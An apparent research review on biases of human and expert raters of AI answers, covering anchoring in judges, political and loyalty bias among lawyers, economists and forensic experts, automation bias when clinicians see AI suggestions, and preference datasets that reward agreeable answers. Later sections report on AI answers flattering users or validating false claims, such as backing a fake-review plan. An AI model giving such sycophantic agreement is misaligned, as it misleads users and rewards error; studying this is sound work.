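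Sellers usually have some idea of what their house is worth, so an agent could argue that a list price is information. The lawyers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) couldn't make the same argument about the numbers they were given. In one experiment, 39 German judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence.

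In another experiment, 52 junior lawyers set the prosecutor's demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. As Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reports, 79% of them said that this number was not relevant to their sentence. Their sentences were nevertheless about two and a half months longer after a nine than after a three. (Popular accounts, such as a column at interest.co.nz, often turn these junior lawyers into judges.)

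Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* describes an earlier experiment with experienced judges, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer for the same crime.

| Participants | Low and high anchor | Average answers | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
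| Estate agents, first house | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,811 and $75,190 | 41% |
| Business students, same house | $65,900 and $83,900 | $63,571 and $72,196 | 48% |
| Judges and prosecutors, random demand | 3 and 9 months | 4.0 and 6.1 months | 34% |
| Junior lawyers, demand set by dice | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 42% |
| Judges, demand from a student | 12 and 34 months | almost 8 months apart | about 35% |

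The sentencing experiments had no lay group, but they included lawyers at different stages of their careers. According to Englich's review, experienced judges moved as far towards the anchor as junior lawyers did and differed only in feeling much more certain of their sentences. Giving extra weight to confident raters would therefore not protect a developer from this bias.

Having an opposed interest doesn't seem to protect experts much from anchoring either. Englich reports that defence lawyers moved their own recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes an analysis of legal anchoring in which a number from the other side had some effect but did little to reduce the influence of the first.

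One explanation for why expertise fails here is selective accessibility. When a judge asks whether nine months is too high, facts that would justify nine months come to mind, such as the eleven earlier thefts, and they are still in mind when the judge chooses a sentence. An expert knows more such facts than a lay person and so can find more support for any plausible number. On this account, anchoring works through a biased search of memory, which makes it similar to confirmation bias. The older explanation, that people start at the anchor and adjust too little, seems to hold mainly for numbers that people generate themselves and know to be wrong.

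All these participants had to produce a number, and the judges had to compare the anchor with their own view first. A physician who scores an answer from 1 to 7 after seeing another rater's score is in a similar position. The resemblance is weaker for a physician who only has to pick the better of two answers.

### Legal training and political values

The strongest evidence that expertise can keep people's beliefs from biasing their judgments also comes from law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants then answered questions about their values on two scales, one from support for social hierarchy to support for equality and the other from putting the individual first to putting the community first.

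In the first problem, a law banned people from depositing "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in a preserve on the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a fence to keep such people out. The public's rulings varied with who had left the containers, although this has no bearing on whether a refillable container is junk. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77% found the aid workers in breach of the law, against 41% for the fence builders. Among those who favoured equality and community, the figures were 52% and 74%. For lawyers, all four figures lay between 25% and 40%.

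The second problem concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre without knowing that a law forbade it. The centre either offered abortion advice or opposed abortion, and participants had to decide whether the officer's ignorance of the law was a defence.

Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more likely each group was to find a violation when that ruling suited their values.

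| Group | Average effect of values, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Public | 22 (16 to 28) |
| Law students | 12 (−2 to 26) |
| Lawyers | 2 (−12 to 16) |
| Judges | −5 (−17 to 7) |

The judges' interval excludes an effect even half as large as the public's, but the lawyers' interval does not. In the researchers' own comparison, the evidence against an effect is also stronger for the judges than for the lawyers. The judges' results were about 20 times as likely if values had no effect on them as if the effect was 10 points, while the lawyers' results were only about twice as likely. The students may have been anywhere from unaffected to as biased as the public.

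These judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as everyone else when Kahan and colleagues asked them how dangerous climate change and legal marijuana were, so they were not simply less partisan than other people.

### Why training might protect only inside the profession

Better general reasoning would not explain this pattern. Kahan and colleagues cite several studies in which people who were better at careful, analytical reasoning were more divided along political lines, apparently because they were better at finding arguments for their own side. If legal training worked by improving reasoning in general, it should have made the lawyers' political bias worse.

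They propose instead that training teaches people to recognise types of case. A lawyer who reads about the leaking police officer sees a familiar question about mistakes of law and knows which facts matter to it, such as how the statute uses the word "knowingly". The centre's position on abortion isn't one of them. Someone without the training doesn't know which facts matter, so abortion, the most striking fact in the story, can sway their judgment. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this trained perception "situation sense". Outside the law, a lawyer has no stock of cases to draw on and is in the same position as everyone else.

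The same reasoning would apply to the patient who blames the tablet for their headaches. A physician should recognise a question about timing, whatever they think of drug companies. If the patient asked whether the government should ban direct advertising of such tablets, medical training would give the physician no similar pattern to recognise, and their politics could influence which answer they preferred. Developers who ask physicians to rate whole conversations may get scores that mix both kinds of judgment.

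Kahan and colleagues' experiment tested whether lawyers could ignore a political detail that had nothing to do with the law, not whether they could set aside a mistaken opinion about the law itself. A physician's false belief about how often tablets cause headaches is part of their professional knowledge, and trained pattern recognition could bring it to mind faster. The results are therefore good evidence against one source of self-agreement, a rater's politics, but provide little evidence about a profession's own errors.

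The high level of agreement among lawyers also left little room for the manipulation to affect their decisions. In the second problem, between 82% and 95% of lawyers in each compared group found a violation. A problem that split lawyers evenly would have been a harder test, because a slight political lean can change a close decision more easily than a clear one.

Comparing people with different politics also cannot detect a bias they share. In experiments by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, judges were more willing to accept a medical-marijuana claim from a married accountant than from an unemployed 19-year-old on probation, whatever the judges' politics. Wistrich and his co-authors saw this as emotion influencing the law. Kahan and colleagues object that the statute required a serious condition, and the accountant had painful bone cancer while the younger man had mild, occasional seizures.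 The objection is strong for that case, though it doesn't rule out shared sympathies in others.

In an earlier study by Redding and Reppucci, judges and law students read research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The law gave them a narrow test for whether to admit the research as evidence, and the students' opinions on the death penalty influenced their decisions on this question, but the judges' opinions did not. Opinions influenced both groups when they considered whether the research should decide the death penalty's constitutionality, a question with no such test. Kahan and colleagues argue that the constitutional question properly involves values, so the judges' disagreement on it need not be bias.

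### Economists and the names on statements

Economics training may create a loyalty of its own. *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated how far they agreed with 15 statements by prominent economists. Each statement appeared at random with the name of a mainstream economist, the name of a less mainstream one with a different ideology, or no name.

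Agreement was about 7% lower when the same statement was attributed to the less mainstream name. Removing a mainstream name also lowered agreement, so ideology can't be the whole explanation; some participants may have trusted a famous authority. Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019) notes that 82% of participants had said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

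A name can be legitimate evidence, as with the Nobel laureate's name on a manuscript. Javdani and Chang tested whether economists were using names this way. If they were, those who specialised in a statement's topic should have relied less on the name, and those who saw no name should have felt less sure of their answers. Javdani and Chang found neither pattern. The size of the effect did vary with economists' own political views, as one would expect if ideology contributed to it.

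A harder objection is that a name can change what a short statement means. A sentence praising "free competition" would probably suggest one policy if attributed to Milton Friedman and another if attributed to Karl Marx. An economist who agreed with only the first policy might have judged both correctly. The experiment can't separate this from bias, because a one-paragraph quotation leaves so much to interpretation. AI answers are usually longer and more explicit, so a label naming the model would be less able to change their meaning.

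Javdani and Chang later ran a similar experiment with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. A summary by IZA, the labour-economics institute that published it, reports that PhD students were the most biased despite claiming independence. In Kahan and colleagues' study, the estimated bias fell from the public to law students to lawyers, whereas here it was greatest among the most advanced students. The two results are compatible. Kahan and colleagues measured values that people bring with them from outside the profession, while Javdani and Chang measured respect for the profession's own authorities, which years of study could easily strengthen. (People who already admire those authorities may also be more likely to start a PhD.)

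### Research teams with opposed views of immigration

The economists gave quick opinions on short quotations, and they might have been less biased if they had had data and time to analyse it. *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024) examined 158 researchers in 71 teams who were all given the same data and asked whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their positions on immigration policy before starting.

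The teams fitted 1,253 statistical models, and their estimates of how immigration affects support for welfare ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, and teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced it. These differences could arise without anyone falsifying anything, because an analyst has to choose which countries and years to include, how to measure immigration and what to adjust for. Each choice can be defensible even if together they favour one result.

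The researchers chose their own views, so some other difference between the teams could explain part of the gap. Comparatively few participants opposed immigration, so the estimates for that side are less certain. Still, the study matches self-agreement more closely than most do, because it recorded each expert's belief before the work began.

When participants scored one another's methods, teams with strong views on either side received lower marks, and their low-scoring models contributed to the difference in findings. Experts whose own answers were biased could therefore still be useful judges of other people's methods. This is encouraging for expert rating, but the participants were judging research designs, and AI answers often include no description of their method. The result is also in some tension with Koehler's finding that opposed camps of scientists rated research designs according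 to the results.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by the same offenders. They deceived some into believing that they were working for the prosecution and others into believing that they were working for the defence. Assigning the experts a side in this way came close to assigning beliefs at random, which was not possible in the immigration study.

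Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. Some differences were much smaller, and many individual experts may not have been biased.

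Each expert used two scoring instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist requires the assessor to judge traits such as lack of remorse, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts in the file, such as the offender's age and previous convictions. The expert's supposed employer affected scores on the checklist more than scores on the Static-99R. This comparison is unusually informative because the same experts, with the same loyalties, scored the same offenders on both instruments, which differed in how much their scoring rules left to judgment.

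The experts had no known prior opinion of these offenders, and their loyalty came from a short consulting job. A physician who rates answers for an AI company also has a client. If the rating screen showed which answer came from that client's model, Murrie and colleagues' results would be a reason to expect some favouritism, even from a conscientious rater with no view on the medical question.

### Conditions that go with smaller bias

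No study has varied the method, the expert's stake and the feedback together, so any account of when expertise protects against bias must be inferred from studies that also differ in many other ways.

Whether experts share an agreed method is the best-supported explanation for how much they agree. It fits the contrast between the two risk instruments, the judges' agreement on admissibility and the range of findings on immigration, where analysts could choose among many acceptable methods. It also fits the sentencing experiments, because German law sets the range of sentences for shoplifting but no rule decides between five months and eight, and an irrelevant number can affect the judge's choice. However, an agreed method protects accuracy only if the method is sound.

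Having no stake in the outcome seems to protect experts against bias from loyalty, but not against anchoring. A stake can cause bias, since Murrie and colleagues assigned one at random and the scores shifted. But the junior lawyers were influenced by the dice although they had nothing to gain by following them, and the estate agents in Tucson were anchored although they had no commission to earn on the house.

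Fast feedback has the weakest support of the three, although in theory it should matter because experts learn from successes and failures to judge what type of case they are facing. Estate agents regularly find out what houses sell for, yet they anchored about as much as students. Their feedback may mislead them, because if list prices also influence what buyers pay, a valuation close to the list price will often look accurate when the house sells. Judges get slow and patchy feedback, mostly from appeals, but they resisted the influence of their political values in Kahan and colleagues' experiment.

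In the headache case, a physician has a sound, widely shared rule about timing and no obvious stake, so the choice should be fairly safe to trust even if nobody ever tells the physician whether it was right. Good physicians may have reasons to follow different practices on how long a patient should stay on an antidepressant after recovering. If the inference about method is right, self-agreement should be more common on that kind of question than in the headache case. Experts' choices would then need the most checking on the questions where developers have the fewest ways to check them.

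## Experiments in which experts see a suggested answer first

Experts take a long time to check answers from scratch, so developers sometimes have a model propose something for the experts to correct. In *ClinAlign*, for example, physicians edited rubrics drafted by a language model. But an expert who sees the model's proposal first may repeat its mistakes.

Suppose the rating screen tells the physician that an AI grader prefers the answer blaming the tablet. The physician might wrongly agree for any of three reasons:

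- Over-trust, which researchers call automation bias: the physician assumes that the grader is reliable and doesn't check the dates.
- Anchoring: the physician checks the dates but starts from the grader's verdict and moves too little away from it, as they might with a triage note or a patient's own theory.
- Confirmation bias: the physician already blamed the tablet and welcomes the grader's support, but would have dismissed the opposite verdict.

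### Labelling text with and without a model's suggestions

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four experts in international policy to label interviews about AI policy in India. The experts could assign several topics from a list of 20 to each paragraph. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. The transcripts averaged 44 paragraphs, for a total of about 176 in each condition. The experts' agreement with the model averaged 43.9% without its suggestions and 71.5% with them.

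These figures are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. A value of 0% means agreement no better than chance, and 100% means perfect agreement. The experts formed two pairs, and the members of each pair labelled the same two transcripts in opposite conditions. Averaging the published figures within each pair gives very different results.

| Experts | Agreement with the model, no suggestions | Agreement with suggestions |
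|---|---|---|
| First pair | 55% | 66% |
| Second pair | 33% | 78% |
| All four | 43.9% | 71.5% |

The second pair accounts for about four-fifths of the increase, and one of its members was interrupted throughout the task. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but their test treats the paragraphs as independent observations although only four people labelled them. Agreement rose for every expert and on every transcript, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size for experts in general is very uncertain.

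Higher agreement inflates the model's measured accuracy because researchers use the experts' labels as the answer key. Suppose a model labels 100 paragraphs and gets 60 right. If an expert labels the paragraphs alone and makes no mistakes, the model scores 60%. If the expert instead reviews the model's labels and accepts half of the 40 mistakes, the same labels score 80%. In the experiment, the experts chose 44.0% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 71.4% when they had seen its suggestions. The share of the experts' labels that GPT-4 had also chosen rose from 57.7% to 79.5%.

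Some of this increase could be real improvement if the suggestions reminded experts of topics they would have overlooked. Choi and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they could show that the suggestions influenced the experts but not that the experts' labels got worse.

An earlier stage of the study is more concerning. Two experts listed topics from scratch and produced 27, while the other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended with 12. (The pairs read different interviews, which may explain part of the gap.) The second pair mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and seldom added new ones. The final list, which all four experts agreed on, contained five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely, including policing and surveillance. Physicians who edit a model's draft rubric could similarly correct its criteria without noticing that an important one is missing.

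Crowdworkers follow suggestions too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations, many of them about Covid-19 vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. On the vaccine conversations, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when the workers had not seen them, and 81 to 87% when they had. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines the two shares that Choi and colleagues measured, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

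A majority vote among five workers did not protect the results from the influence of GPT-4's suggestions, because all five saw the same ones. Unassisted workers applied one label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, to 4 of 200 excerpts, while workers who saw the suggestions applied it to 19. A researcher using the assisted labels would have thought this motive nearly five times as common as it was in the unassisted labels.

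The policy experts' rise from 44% to 71% was smaller than the crowdworkers' rise from 40% to over 80%, but this does not show that expertise helps. The tasks differed, and the crowd figures are for majorities of five, while the expert figures are for individuals. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether domain experts anchor less and reject suggestions more confidently.

### Annotators who corrected the model

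Other annotators have been more critical. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) recruited 21 social science students to judge whether tweets supported or opposed the government's pandemic measures. One group of seven worked without suggestions. The other two groups saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that researchers had labelled. For one of these two groups, the model also learned from each student's own labels.

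The students accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and this rate hardly changed between the first and second rounds. They corrected many mistakes. For example, one group changed the label of 99 tweets from "comment" to "unrelated". One of these tweets was about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip, and the program had probably mislabelled it because it mentioned protective measures.

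A stable acceptance rate is evidence that the students' trust did not grow over time. It doesn't show how well they chose which suggestions to reject, because a student could accept 70% by rejecting only wrong ones or by rejecting 30% at random. The students who saw suggestions were more accurate on a set of test tweets (91% and 83%, compared with 71% for those who worked alone). But the suggestions for those tweets were almost always right, so accepting all of them would have scored even higher. Beck and colleagues also excluded one student who had accepted nearly every suggestion after less than a second on each tweet, which was reasonable for building a dataset but removed the clearest case of over-trust.

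The same paper cites three earlier studies in which suggested labels caused no measurable bias among expert annotators. Two involved marking parts of speech and picking out clinical terms, where written rules probably settle most cases. Choosing among 20 policy topics requires more judgment, which may be why the suggestions influenced the policy experts so much. This would fit the earlier comparison of forensic instruments, in which experts' loyalty had less effect when the scoring rules were stricter.

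### Wrong suggestions about medical images

Researchers need cases with known answers to find out whether suggestions make experts less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had set the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

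*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI markings and once without. The AI had marked something harmless on half of the scans. The table gives both experiments' results by level of experience.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless scans called clear, no AI | Harmless scans called clear, AI false alarm |
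|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Even very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, though they resisted better than their less experienced colleagues. On a score of how far radiologists followed suggestions that were too high, the inexperienced averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

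Wrong suggestions may not have caused the whole drop in accuracy. The researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been harder than the rest, and correct suggestions probably raised accuracy on the others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the figures measure how radiologists responded to a simulated system and can't be applied directly to practice.

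The aneurysm experiment includes the missing comparison, because the same readers also saw the same scans without AI. But each figure comes from only 30 readings by three people, so the very experienced group's perfect stability could be luck. The false alarms had a large effect on the inexperienced readers, who called 19 of 30 harmless scans clear without AI and only 7 with it.

A newer mammography study also recorded where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked the mammogram as clear. They also looked less at the images that contained cancer. Looking less points to over-trust in particular, because a radiologist who was only anchoring might examine the image thoroughly and still adjust their judgment too little.

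### Physicians who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether physicians trained in AI still follow mistaken advice from a language model. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

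This comparison can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, since good advice may have raised the other group's scores. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below what they achieved without help. The review also notes that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI outputs, which supports hiring specialists for this kind of work.

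Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians, some with access to a language model and others with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have asked the model poor questions, and others may have shown confirmation bias by dismissing answers that contradicted their own. Average scores can't distinguish these explanations.

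*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) varied when clinicians saw the AI's opinion. The 70 clinicians were 85% accurate when they saw it first, 82% when they saw it as a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources. Seeing the suggestion first therefore did no obvious harm on average. But when the model is usually right, a physician who copied it without checking could also do well in such a trial. Developers need experts most on the cases where the model is wrong, and those cases have little effect on the average.

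The strongest contrary evidence comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the study found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. These physicians evidently did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale. They might still have followed it on particular points, especially where it was close to what they would have written anyway. The researchers did not plant errors to test for this.

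### Pathologists who had already given their own estimate

To detect confirmation bias, a researcher has to know what the expert thought before seeing the suggestion. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) recorded this by first asking 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts saw the same images again with an AI system's estimate. In each round, they made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown.

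The team's second paper, *Stuck on Suggestions* by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), measures over-trust by counting the correct judgments that experts reversed when they had AI assistance. Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to match the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to match the AI's right answer. Although more of these switches were wrong than right, the experts' average error across all the images fell from about 14 to 12 percentage points.

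The 7% understates how often experts abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one when they had the chance. They could only do this on images that they had first judged correctly and the AI got wrong, but the 560 includes every image.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how heavily the final estimate depended on the AI's estimate and on the expert's own first estimate. The weights were 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the expert's. Reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. The least and most experienced bands therefore differed by about 0.18, although only two participants were in the lowest band.

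A weight of 0.44 is not necessarily a bias, because people should give roughly equal weight to their own judgment and to independent advice that is about as good. The experts did lean towards the AI even when its estimate was worse than theirs, but they had no sure way to know when it was worse.

The method can also attribute changes to the AI that it did not cause. Suppose an image has 40% tumour cells, and an expert first estimates 50%. Two weeks later the expert looks more carefully, ignores the AI's estimate of 40%, and says 42%. The expert's estimate has moved eight of the ten points towards the AI's, so the calculated reliance would be 0.8. Some of the 38 reversals could have happened in the same way, when an expert near the 25% line gave a different answer the second time. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much estimates change on their own.

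The 2024 paper looks for confirmation bias in cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong. When the AI's estimate was close to the expert's and wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's own had a weight of 0.25. When the two were more than 15 points apart, the AI's weight was 0.43 and the expert's was 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI had supported their mistake, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

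The difference in weights is probably exaggerated. When two numbers are close together, it is hard to calculate which one influenced a third. The researchers also filtered the groups differently, since only the group with similar estimates had to have all its errors in the same direction. On the simpler scale of reliance, the averages were 0.55 and 0.49. It can also be reasonable to distrust an AI whose estimate is far from one's own, just as a reviewer can reasonably suspect a flaw in a surprising study.

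Experts working against a countdown relied more on the AI overall, but their reliance depended less on whether it agreed with them. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that over-trust dominates when people hurry. If so, giving raters more time might reduce over-trust but leave confirmation bias as strong as before, or stronger.

### What each design can detect

| Experiment | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
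|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues; Beck and colleagues | How closely raters follow suggestions | Which of the three biases is responsible |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Also whether saying that the suggestions come from AI adds to their effect | Whether raters favour suggestions that match their own view |
| Dratsch and colleagues; the ChatGPT trial with planted errors | How much worse experts do with wrong advice than with right advice | Whether wrong advice is worse than none, and which bias is responsible |
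| The aneurysm experiment | Harm from false alarms, compared with no AI | Whether readers over-trust or anchor |
| The mammography study of eye movements | Reduced checking, a sign of over-trust | Whether readers also anchor on what the AI reports |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Whether advice has more influence when it matches the expert's view | Whether experts over-trust or anchor |

Over-trust depends on the source of a suggestion, whereas anchoring can occur even with a meaningless number, as it did for the German lawyers who threw dice. Schroeder and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects. They told some crowdworkers that the suggestions came from AI and gave others the same suggestions without a source, and both groups followed them closely. This fits anchoring better than a special trust in machines, although workers might trust any suggestion from the task's organisers.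 None of the experiments with experts compared a machine's suggestion with the same suggestion from a random source.

Two other studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite are closer to self-agreement. Rosenbacke asked medical professionals to assess the risk of recurring ear infections with AI help. When the AI confirmed a wrong initial judgment, almost none of the physicians changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Physicians had little reason to reconsider when a second opinion agreed with them, so this result shows the harm a shared mistake can do more than a fault in their reasoning.

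In the other study, Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists preferred AI recommendations that matched their own judgment, and that those who rated their own expertise higher were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't. Experience might therefore protect experts from a machine's errors partly by making them trust themselves more, but the same confidence would lead them to reject a correct AI answer when their own judgment is wrong.

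## Human preference datasets rated by crowdworkers and experts

The radiologists and pathologists in those experiments were making their own diagnoses or estimates. In preference datasets, raters choose between AI answers. Developers train models on these choices, so the datasets are the most direct evidence on whether raters reward agreement. Most of that evidence comes from crowdworkers and ordinary users, and little comes from experts.

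### Where the claim about raters began

Sharma and colleagues examined crowdworkers' choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

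The model controlled for truthfulness, as far as GPT-4 could judge it, but did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. A second test used only users who were wrong. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each prompt, five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and used a reward model to pick the best.

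The raters usually chose the correction over the answer that agreed with the user, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no public error to defend. Those who chose the agreeing answer may have shared the misconception, found the answer persuasive, or sided with the user out of politeness. Nobody asked them beforehand what they believed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

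"Harder" here means that the model Claude 2 rated the misconception as more likely to be true. Sharma and colleagues recommended more thorough fact-checking for a definitive test, so some of the hardest items may be partly true. No experts took the test, but the result still fits the argument for hiring them, because crowdworkers did worst where the truth was least obvious.

### Grading whether agreement was appropriate

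Bhattacharjee and colleagues went back to HH-RLHF and added two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Their main improvement was to judge the user's claim before judging the answer. A language model acts as the grader. It lists the claims in the user's message and gives each one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. ("My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable.)

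The grader then classifies how the answer treats each claim, on a scale of agreeableness from 0 to 6:

| Score | Type of response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge |
| 1 | Soft challenge |
| 2 | Clarifying questions |
| 3 | Neutral |
| 4 | Omission of a relevant concern |
| 5 | Implicit validation |
| 6 | Explicit validation |

An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The answer that blames the tablet for headaches that began two weeks earlier would count.

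Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers themselves, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that the majority had not, so it probably overcounts inappropriate agreement. Its labels on the preference data are less certain. When the researchers regraded pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena with two other models, the share of answers flagged ranged from 31% to 42%, and agreement among the graders was only moderate.

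The main measure is a margin, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users judging answers to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
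| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Developers would want some of this preference, because raters should favour an answer that confirms a true claim. When the user's factual claim was valid, the margin was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Raters with a general taste for flattery should also favour agreement when the user is wrong, and the datasets differ in those cases.

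| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The moral and interpersonal category covers users' judgments of other people and what they deserve. In one of the researchers' examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant plans to destroy his ratings with reviews from several fake accounts. An agreeable answer goes along with the plan, while a less agreeable one accepts the grievance but objects to the fake reviews.

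On invalid claims of this kind, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers slightly favoured it, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A general preference for agreement should have produced a clear margin for the more agreeable answer in all three datasets, so the claim that human raters reward flattery is too general.

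### Who rates, and under what instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' roles explain part of the difference. A Chatbot Arena voter is the user (author-coupled labelling), so the tenant whose plan an answer criticises also rates that answer. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined being the user. Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values, which may have encouraged its annotators to consider more than their own satisfaction.

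Even Chatbot Arena's voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (a margin of −3.5 points) when the user had made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction. The margin in favor of agreement was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). One possible reason is that people with a lot at stake want to hear that their belief is true, while crowdworkers playing such people find it easier to be careful.

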